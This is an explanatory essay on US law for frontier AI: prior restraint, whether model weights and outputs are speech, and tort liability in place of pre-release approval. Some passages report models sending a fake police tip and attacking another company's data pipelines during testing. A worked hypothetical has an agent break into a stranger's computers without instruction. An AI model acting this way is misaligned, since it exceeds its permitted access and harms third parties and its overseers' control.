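Neil Chilson doubts that laboratory tests can predict how people will use a general-purpose model. His doubt applies to all three bills, though less to a test of one specific ability, such as finding flaws in software, than to a certificate of overall safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a review requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency would have to approve models without proper review or make companies wait, as importers of books once waited at the London docks.

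The institute also questions the plan in both MONITOR and FRONTIER to rely on private evaluators. It suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. Private evaluators who depend on a few clients would have some reason to please them, even if they were paid the same whatever the result.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a voluntary alternative to compulsory approval. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggested that private bodies supervised by the government should certify developers that choose to take part, in return for some protection from lawsuits. A company could still release a model without a certificate, so the government would have no way to stop a reckless company that was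 willing to risk being sued.

Requiring approval can also protect established companies from competition, as licensing once protected the Stationers' Company. Stan argues that the secret framework can have this effect because a small developer cannot prepare for rules it has never seen. Publishing the rules would remove that disadvantage but not the cost of compliance, which a large company can afford more easily.

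Political abuse is the hardest objection to answer by improving the tests. The Center for American Progress imagines officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's because the president's family had invested in the rival. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since it tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and has issued a separate order against what it calls "woke AI". The think tank therefore fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. They could do this much more easily in a private negotiation over a launch date than through a published test of cyberattack skills.

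## Would American courts treat approval of AI models as a prior restraint?

No American court has ruled on a law requiring approval before the release of an AI model, because Congress has not passed one. A developer challenging such a law would have to persuade judges that releasing a model is speech. If the developer succeeded, the government would be defending a licensing system, which Blackstone thought incompatible with a free press. Courts might still uphold the law. The Supreme Court has let states license films under strict conditions, and in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article because he feared it could contribute to a nuclear war.

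### How Blackstone's rule entered American law

As late as 1907, the Supreme Court described press freedom much as Blackstone had. In *Patterson v. Colorado*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the main purpose of the constitutional guarantees was to prevent previous restraints, and that governments could still punish publications they considered harmful. In 1919, when the Court upheld a conviction for circulating leaflets against the military draft, he conceded that the First Amendment might prohibit more than previous restraints.

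The Court first used the rule to strike down a law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near and Howard Guilford published the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused the police of protecting gangsters and printed a great deal of abuse of Jews. Some of its reporting was sound. According to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, an abridged edition of the opinion, the paper's stories led to a gangster's conviction. A 1925 Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A state court closed the *Saturday Press*, first temporarily and then permanently, and the publishers would have been in contempt of court if they had resumed publication.

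The judge had acted on issues already published, whereas under licensing as Blackstone knew it, an official read the work before it came out. But Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for a five-to-four majority, called the procedure "the essence of censorship", because a publisher could avoid suppression only by satisfying a judge that his charges were true and that he had good motives for printing them. Hughes reasoned that if a legislature could demand that proof from one newspaper, it could demand it from any newspaper at any time, even before publication. Officials who were falsely accused could sue for libel instead.

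Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting, replied that the law applied only to a business that a court had already found to be a nuisance. He quoted Joseph Story's version of Blackstone's rule, in which freedom from prior restraint comes with responsibility for injuring others. In Butler's view, Minnesota was responding to an abuse that had already happened.

Because Butler lost, the American rule against prior restraint covers judges as well as licensers. It could therefore apply even if the government waited until an AI model had been released and done harm before seeking an order to withdraw it, since the order would also stop everyone from using the model in future.

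Hughes accepted that the rule had exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, a government could stop people from obstructing recruitment or from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". It could also act against obscenity and incitement to violence. None of these exceptions was at issue in the case, so Hughes did not have to say how far they went.

The sailing dates of troopships are dangerous because an enemy can use them, whatever anyone thinks of the war. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon is dangerous in the same way. But a judge can read a list of sailing dates and forbid only that list, while blocking a model also prevents all its harmless uses.

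### Secret documents and the hydrogen bomb

On 13 June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government obtained a temporary order against the newspaper two days later, and the *Washington Post* then started its own series. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not overcome it. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions.

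The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only Justice Byron White joined his opinion. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea, and Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction at all. Even so, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, treats direct, immediate and irreparable harm as what the government must show to justify an outright ban on publication.

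An AI regulator could seldom meet Stewart's test as he worded it. If officials thought a model had a one in fifty chance of helping someone cause a pandemic, they could not say that releasing it would "surely" do so, and the test makes no exception for unlikely harms that would kill many people.

The government's case in 1971 was also weak because Congress had not authorised it to seek such injunctions, as White and Justice Thurgood Marshall stressed. White suggested that the government might still prosecute the newspapers after publication, though it never did. It did prosecute Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct.

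*United States v. Progressive* came closer to the argument for approving AI models. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article to show how secrecy kept citizens out of debates about nuclear weapons. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions on information about nuclear weapon design applied even to a private person who had worked it out himself. Unlike in 1971, the government had a statute that let it ask for an injunction.

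Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody would have any rights to protect. He concluded that the government had met Stewart's test.

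That conclusion is doubtful, because Stewart asked whether the damage was sure to happen and Warren thought only that it was possible. In effect, Warren argued that a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe can outweigh a certain but limited loss of freedom. People who want AI models approved before release often reason the same way. His decision gives them a precedent, though a weak one, since no higher court reviewed it.

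In September 1979, while *The Progressive*'s appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped the case, ending an injunction that had lasted about six months, and the magazine printed the article in its November issue. There is no public evidence that the article helped anyone build a bomb, although that does not prove the risk was negligible.

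Warren's injunction failed because other people could piece together the same secret. Nobody can rebuild a frontier model from library books, because training one takes a vast amount of computing power. An order to keep a model's weights private would therefore probably work better than Warren's did, at least until someone stole the weights or a rival published a comparable model.

Mark and Scher consider a law that would classify dangerous AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research, although AI research is easier to reproduce. They expect courts to treat such a law as an outright ban on publication, which they call a "classic" prior restraint. They also point out that leaks are hard to punish afterwards, because a public trial may force the government to confirm or disclose more secrets. Agencies therefore often discipline the leaker quietly or let the matter drop.

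### When can the government require a licence?

In 1961 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to hold that licensing films was always unconstitutional. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, then showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film. A Maryland court still convicted him, because showing a film without a licence was itself a crime, as printing a harmless almanac without one had been under the 1662 Act.

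The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Brennan's opinion allowed states to license films only if they followed certain procedures. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the status quo, and the court must decide promptly. An official can therefore delay a film, but only a judge can ban it permanently. Maryland rewrote its law to comply and continued licensing films until 1981.

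The 1662 Act had none of these safeguards. To satisfy *Freedman*, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would need a deadline by which officials had to either approve a model or sue. A law that only let officials block releases would satisfy *Freedman* more easily, but the government would still have to justify each block quickly in court.

Later cases relaxed these requirements for licences that do not depend on what a speaker says. In 1990 several justices thought that Dallas did not have to go to court each time it refused to license a sexually oriented business, provided that it decided quickly and the applicant could get prompt review. They reasoned partly that someone whose whole business is at stake has more reason to sue than a cinema owner, who may just give up on a single film. In 2002 the Court held that Chicago did not need the *Freedman* procedures for permits to hold large events in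 its parks, because the rules applied whatever the event was about, but that it did need standards clear enough for a court to review.

Frontier developers are more like the Dallas businesses than like Freedman, since they can afford lawyers and have a lot to lose. Whether an approval law counted as neutral would depend on its wording. A law that tested whether a model could break into a computer network would have a good chance of counting as neutral, but if it tested whether the model's answers were misleading or unfair, officials would have to judge content, and courts would probably require the full *Freedman* procedure or strike the law down.

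Mark and Scher call an approval process with procedural safeguards an "administrative" prior restraint and expect courts to permit it for AI, even if models are speech. Their view reverses Blackstone's priorities, since he objected most to licensing. It is still a reasonable reading of the modern cases, in which the procedure often matters more than the label. But the publisher of a revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, cautions that the subject is outside its expertise and that the paper is only a starting point.

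Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle to approval. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. An agency that based an approval system on older powers would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge even if the First Amendment did not apply. They also worry that the procedures agencies must follow to make rules are too slow for AI.

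Informal pressure can also be a prior restraint. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It had no power to ban books, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was a system of prior restraint without any safeguards. In 2024 the Court unanimously repeated that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

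These cases could matter more to AI companies than *Freedman* as long as federal reviews remain formally voluntary. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers protected expression. A company would still have to prove that officials had threatened it. The Rhode Island distributors could show the court the commission's letters, whereas an AI company may have only its own account of a conversation. The company would also have to be willing to sue a government whose cooperation it needs.

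### Can a developer ignore an invalid order?

The answer depends on whether the order comes from a statute or from a judge. Two cases about the same civil rights campaign illustrate the difference. In April 1963 Martin Luther King and other ministers marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite a state judge's injunction against marching without a permit. The judge punished them for contempt, and in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) the Supreme Court upheld the punishment by five votes to four. The Court accepted that there were serious doubts about whether the injunction was constitutional, but held that the ministers should have asked a court to lift it before they marched.

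Two years later the Court overturned the conviction of one of those ministers, Fred Shuttlesworth, for taking part in the Good Friday march without a permit. The city's permit law gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and the Court held that people may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law and challenge it if prosecuted. Freedman had done the same with his film. But someone under an injunction must usually obey it while appealing, unless the injunction is transparently invalid or the courts have frustrated attempts to get it reviewed.

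A developer convinced that an approval law was unconstitutional could therefore release its model and defend itself later. If it published the weights and then lost the case, the court could punish the company but could not recover the copies. A government worried about an irreversible release would need an injunction before the company acted, because a company that disobeyed the injunction could not defend itself by showing that the judge had been wrong. Even an injunction only threatens punishment for contempt and would not stop someone determined to upload the files.

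### Is an AI model speech?

The prior restraint question matters only if the First Amendment covers the release of a model. A court could protect a model's source code, its weights or its outputs without protecting the other two. Engineers write the source code, which is the readable instructions for training and running the model. Training produces the weights, and running the model produces outputs, such as text and images.

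Developers' strongest precedents concern source code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a licence from the State Department to share an encryption program, and the department refused. He sued and won. In 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* required. The court later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing took place.

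Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks people have read too much into that case. Other appeals courts have agreed that source code can be speech, but in 2001 one of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Rozenshtein cites the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that anything can express information about itself. A bank robbery, for example, can teach someone how to rob a bank without being speech.

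Rozenshtein thinks weights are clearly not speech, because they control what a computer does and even a skilled engineer cannot read them. Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which the Ninth Circuit declined to call speech. But they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other.

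Rozenshtein concedes that users may have a right to use a model even if its weights are not speech. The object code of a video game may not be speech either, but the government still could not ban the game, because people have a right to play it. In 2024 he thought this right would rarely protect the distribution of weights, because most people use models that run on a company's servers, but Vagle finds that models with public weights are now surging in popularity. An approval law would also cover the models that companies run on their own servers, so a developer could argue that it cut users off completely, and the government could not defeat that argument just by showing that weights are not speech.

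Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, relies on the same right of users. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to tell the post office they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. The justices relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, so they did not have to decide whether its foreign authors had any. By the same logic, a user could have a right to read what a model produces even though the model has no rights. Barthold also rejects the argument that models are merely products, because books and films are products too.

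His claim that AI companies exercise editorial control, as newspapers and social media companies do, is weaker. When the Court discussed social media companies in 2024, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection would apply if a company left the decisions to an AI system, because there might then be no human choosing what to say. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for bomb designs has made a choice, but it has not chosen the words of most of the model's answers.

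In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib bases his argument on this gap. Companies design chatbots to say almost anything, including things that neither the company nor the user has thought of or agrees with. He argues that a chatbot's answer is not the user's speech, just as another person's answer would not be, nor the company's, just as a child's words are not the parents'. He accepts that the First Amendment still gives weaker protection to activities and tools that help people speak, such as listening and loudspeakers. Mark and Scher expect courts to go further and treat most outputs as the speech of the person using the model, even when the model distorts what that person meant.

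A developer's chances of defeating an approval requirement would depend heavily on how much protection courts give to model outputs. One Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of how companies make them and what they are made of, though it concedes that this is open to dispute. If courts accepted this claim, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that judges will be more deferential and will often apply intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden speech no more than necessary.

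Preventing mass deaths would be a sufficient purpose under either standard. The dispute would be over the evidence and whether a less drastic measure would work, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a limited release. A law confined to a few tested abilities could plausibly survive even strict scrutiny, but a law that let officials refuse any model they considered unsafe would be at risk under both standards.

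In 2025 a federal judge in Florida expressed doubt that chatbot outputs are speech. After a boy killed himself following conversations with a chatbot styled on a *Game of Thrones* character, his mother sued the company behind it. The judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left the question open for later in the case, but the case settled, so no appeals court reviewed her doubts.

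In October 2026, Vagle proposed putting First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights. The proposal does not depend on whether courts would treat approval as a prior restraint. If Congress took those protections from *Freedman*, it would have to publish its criteria, set a short deadline and make officials prove their case to a judge. A law with these rules would be much more likely to survive if a court later decided that models were speech. The rules would also limit political abuse, which is a good reason to adopt them even if no court requires it.

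The drawback is that the government would have to act with less evidence. Officials who needed six months to test a model could not meet a deadline of a few weeks, and a judge might have to decide quickly about a danger that experts disagreed on. Under *Freedman*, the government loses if doubt remains. That is sensible for a film, but Judge Warren refused to make the government bear that risk in the hydrogen bomb case.

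### Does the Constitution limit liability too?

If a model's outputs are speech, the First Amendment also restricts punishing harm afterwards, which is what Castro and others who oppose approval on free-speech grounds recommend. The Supreme Court sided with Madison over Blackstone in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 over an advertisement containing several mistakes. The Court overturned the award and held that a public official suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The justices cited Madison's attack on the Sedition Act and treated heavy damages as a threat to free speech comparable to a criminal penalty.

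Strict liability for speech is especially hard to defend. In *Smith v. California* (1959) the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. Under such a law, a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books he had not. Lord Mansfield had come close to imposing the same liability on John Almon in 1770. In 1974 the Court also ruled out strict liability when private people sue publishers and broadcasters for defamation.

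Minnesota's strict-liability law on nudification, which took effect on 1 August 2026, will test how far these decisions apply to AI. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original did not. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, so a thousand images could cost a company $500 million. A person shown in an image can also sue for up to three times the actual damage, plus punitive damages. The law exempts software that requires substantial technical skill from the user, which seems to cover much traditional photo editing.

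Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued in July, arguing that Minnesota's nudify ban restricts free speech. The company says it already forbids the images the law covers, has safeguards against them, and has sued users who it alleges evaded those safeguards. Under strict liability, none of this would be a defence. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as xAI reads the law, all that matters is whether a user managed to make a prohibited image. In a statement filed in the case, the US Justice Department took no side on whether to block the law, but argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

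Reason's *Minnesota's nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) argues that xAI should win because the law covers too much. The law has no exception for consent, so a service could be liable for letting a woman generate a picture of herself in a bikini. It also has no exception for satire, although it covers only images realistic enough to deceive a reasonable person, which excludes obvious cartoons. Minnesota could fix most of these problems by adding exceptions. In 2020 the state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, but that law applied only if the person sharing them knew, or should have known, that the subject had not agreed.

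The trial judge, Donovan Frank, refused on 4 September to suspend the law. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and he wrote "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold while it considers the appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny), so it is weak evidence of what the judges think about strict liability for AI.

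A slightly clearer signal came from another xAI case, over a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI argued that the law forces it to speak. On 4 March a federal judge declined to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. xAI has appealed. If it wins, Congress could find it harder to require the disclosures that both approval and liability depend on.

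Companies have also begun to raise the First Amendment in ordinary lawsuits over deaths. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Such cases may depend on what the company knew about the danger, which Kosseff also sees as an issue in the Minnesota appeal. If courts required proof of actual knowledge, a developer could reduce its legal risk by looking less closely at how people misuse its models. A negligence standard would avoid that problem because a court could hold the company responsible for what it should have known.

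## How would liability for harm replace approval before release?

American courts can already make an AI company pay for harm, mostly through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Opponents of approval before release can therefore point to an existing system, much as the Commons pointed to the common law in 1695. But judges developed tort law for harm caused by people and ordinary products. Writers on AI disagree about whether it is adequate now, could become adequate if legislatures changed it, or will always need regulation alongside it.

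### How much work can liability do?

Adam Thierer, who opposes requiring approval before release, sees no need for a new system. In the article that Encode carried, he called responding to harm afterwards "the heart and soul" of how America governs computing and digital communication. He also opposes approval because he worries that officials would end up checking speech, a concern the article links to the history of press censorship. He conceded that they could probably check some kinds of safety without checking speech. Neither reason establishes whether lawsuits would make AI companies careful enough.

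Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, have argued that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October, shortly after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House task force on superintelligence warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that ignored the warning (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

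This enthusiasm for liability is hard to reconcile with the federal "light-touch" framework that The Fulcrum describes. Under that framework, developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. Anyone who opposes approval before release because companies will be liable for harm later weakens that argument by also supporting limits on their liability.

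In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making liability the main way of governing AI, though he thinks current tort law is too weak to do this. His argument starts with negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. A developer earns the revenue from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk, so it will spend too little on safety unless the law makes it pay. Governments could tax the risk instead of imposing liability, as some tax carbon. Weil thinks a tax suits carbon because economists can estimate the harm from an extra ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects that the risk of a company's decision will be hard to price in advance, but that people will often be able to trace the harm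 to a particular system.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) favours strict liability because he expects courts in negligence cases to ask too little of developers. He gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil predicts that courts will similarly check whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a powerful model at all. A company that has to pay for any harm has a reason to ask itself that question, and to fund safety research that no regulator has thought to require.

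van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see liability as a way to fill gaps. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation, which in their account could include licensing. They turned to tort law partly because the United States had almost no regulation of frontier AI when they wrote, but they think it would stay useful even with strong regulation. Courts can judge a new technology case by case without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in many states than one agency. A developer that broke a safety rule would risk paying damages as well as a fine. Obeying the rules does not normally protect a company from being sued, so it would have some reason to do more than they require.

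The doubts about relying on tort law are mostly practical. If a thief uses a model to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may do great damage without injuring anyone or destroying any property. Claims can take years, and most settle before a judge has clarified the law. A company that fears a negligence suit may also avoid investigating its model's risks, because its records could become evidence against it. And damages cannot deter harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

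Weil replied in August 2024. He agreed with van der Merwe and his co-authors that judges might develop the law too slowly, so he wanted legislatures to announce the rules early. Because companies respond to the liability they expect, a clear statute could change their behaviour before any case reached a verdict. He disagreed more sharply with their worry that strict liability would discourage innovation that mainly benefits other people. Governments can subsidise those benefits directly, he answered, and excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because no jury has to decide what a careful AI company would have done. For harm too large to compensate, he proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, and compulsory insurance.

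Weil's strongest reply is that a regulator has to estimate a model's risks before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine how a particular system failed. That gives liability an advantage if people can recover from the first failure.

Both articles propose combining liability with regulation, but they differ over which to rely on more. Weil concedes that tort law cannot deal with election disinformation or with some indirect effects of publishing a model. For example, if Meta released a model, Chinese companies learned from it and OpenAI then rushed out something dangerous in response, no court would make Meta pay. He therefore accepts that open models may need direct regulation. He also recognises that developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

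### An agent breaks into a stranger's computers

ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) distinguishes AI agents, which act on their own to achieve a goal, from earlier systems, which mainly sorted information or produced text and images. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to reduce its delivery costs. The agent runs on a model that a large developer built and operates. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a haulage company's computers to look for cheaper deliveries and corrupts the booking database. The haulier spends $100,000 on repairs and loses $300,000 of business while its lorries stand idle.

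In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that during internal testing its models had attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

A contract between the developer and the retailer can settle which of them pays for losses, but the haulier never agreed to one. The main federal law against hacking is not much help either, because it requires proof of intent, and neither company intended the break-in. That leaves tort law, under which the haulier could try three kinds of claim.

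| Claim | What the haulier must prove | Who pays if it wins | Who bears the loss if both companies took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable damage | The developer, the retailer or both, depending on who was careless | The haulier |
| Product liability | The agent is a product, and a defect in it caused the damage | The developer, as manufacturer, and sometimes a company that sold the product | Usually the haulier, if the alleged defect is in the design or warnings |
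| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The developer's activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the kind of damage that made it so | The developer | The developer |

To win a negligence claim, the haulier would have to identify something the developer should have done but didn't. It might argue that the developer should have tested whether the agent entered systems without permission, and that this test would have led the developer to fix the problem. The developer would struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable if it had publicly warned that agents might behave this way. Evidence that the developer broke a safety law or ignored common industry practice would also help the haulier.

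The best evidence would probably be in the developer's records. The haulier could demand them after suing but would need experts to interpret them. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that many leading researchers have close ties to AI companies. The retailer could also be liable if, for example, it had ignored warnings or given the agent far more access than it needed. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, whom Eastland quotes, says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

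Product liability is often less strict than people assume. Courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that the doctrine, where courts do apply it, mixes strict rules with ones that resemble negligence. In many states the haulier would have to show that the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, such as an agent that asked permission before entering another company's system. This could be easier than proving carelessness if a rival already sold such an agent.

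The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would apply product liability to AI under federal law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. An unrequested break-in seems to fit that description. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a company that deploys an AI system could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The retailer did neither, so the developer would probably pay.

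The rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers activities such as storing explosives in a town. Judges consider how serious the danger is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, compares frontier AI with blasting, which carries a high risk even with safeguards. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

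However, courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually do not apply the rule to a manufacturer whose product has left its control. The developer in this example still runs the model on its own servers, so the haulier could argue that the developer never gave up control. Hugging Face would have an even better argument, because OpenAI was testing the models itself. A developer that published its weights would have the best defence, even though it could not take its model back.

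Even a successful claim might not recover the whole $400,000. American courts often refuse to compensate people for purely financial losses when they have no contract with the defendant, and courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. If a court ruled that the data didn't count, the haulier might recover nothing, even from a careless developer.

Weil is most concerned about harm that nobody could have prevented by taking reasonable care. Stanciuc quotes him warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 to close this gap. Under the bill, the haulier would have to prove that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and that neither the retailer nor any company that had adapted the model intended the break-in or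 could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been.

Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, and many people doubt that an AI system has one. The bill would let a jury presume that the agent had the state of mind the jury would infer from the same conduct by a human, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption. John Locke's plan for the press similarly made the named printer or bookseller responsible by default.

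A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. The haulier could then collect all its damages from any company found liable, and that company could seek contributions from the others. This would help if one of them could not pay what the court awarded. The bill would also cancel contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, because a small firm using someone else's model can do little to test or repair it.

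### What if nobody agrees on the risk?

Weil's most distinctive argument for liability begins with the fact that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. An agency that approves models has to settle on an estimate, or act as if it had one. Suppose some officials think a new agent has a one in ten chance of causing $50 million of damage to third parties, while others put the chance at one in 10,000. The expected damage is $5 million on the higher estimate and $5,000 on the lower. A $500,000 safeguard that would remove the risk is worth buying if the chance is above one in 100, so the agency has to take a side to decide whether to require it.

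Under strict liability, officials can leave that estimate to the developer. It buys the safeguard if it thinks the risk is high and can release the agent without one if it thinks the risk is low, but it has to pay the $50 million if the damage occurs. The developer usually knows more about its model than officials do, and liability gives it a financial reason to get the estimate right.

Weil was answering Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules and thought it too early to rely on tort law while people were still working out what to expect of AI. Weil saw this uncertainty as the reason to use liability. Frazier also worried that companies would have to follow dozens of different state laws. Weil replied that strict liability doesn't prescribe precautions, so less can vary between states. A developer would still want to know which states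 had adopted it.

The argument is weaker for negligence. Without some view of how large the risk was, a jury cannot easily decide whether a company should have spent $500,000 on a safeguard, so jurors would face the same disagreement among experts. Weil's proposal for punitive damages has the same difficulty, since jurors would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of a catastrophe that did not happen.

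Developers also disagree with each other about the risk, which is a more serious problem. Van der Merwe and his co-authors compare it to the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. If ten companies had equally dangerous models, the first to release one might well be the company that most underestimated the danger. A developer that sincerely believed the one in 10,000 estimate would not buy the safeguard, because its expected loss from a $50 million judgment would be only $5,000. The three authors would therefore require every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever it believed about the risk.

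Weil would instead require developers to buy insurance, so that each had to persuade a more cautious company, the insurer, to share its view of the risk. But he accepts that a developer might be unable to release a model if it could afford neither a policy nor the money to cover the risk itself. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation in advance. The insurer would have some of a licenser's power, although it would lose money if it approved a dangerous model.

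Liability also needs some political agreement at the start. Legislators who think the risks of AI are small may see no reason to pass a strict liability law or to require approval. But liability would be easier to agree on than approval, because legislators could agree that a developer should pay for the damage its agents do without agreeing on how much damage to expect.

### The law in December 2026

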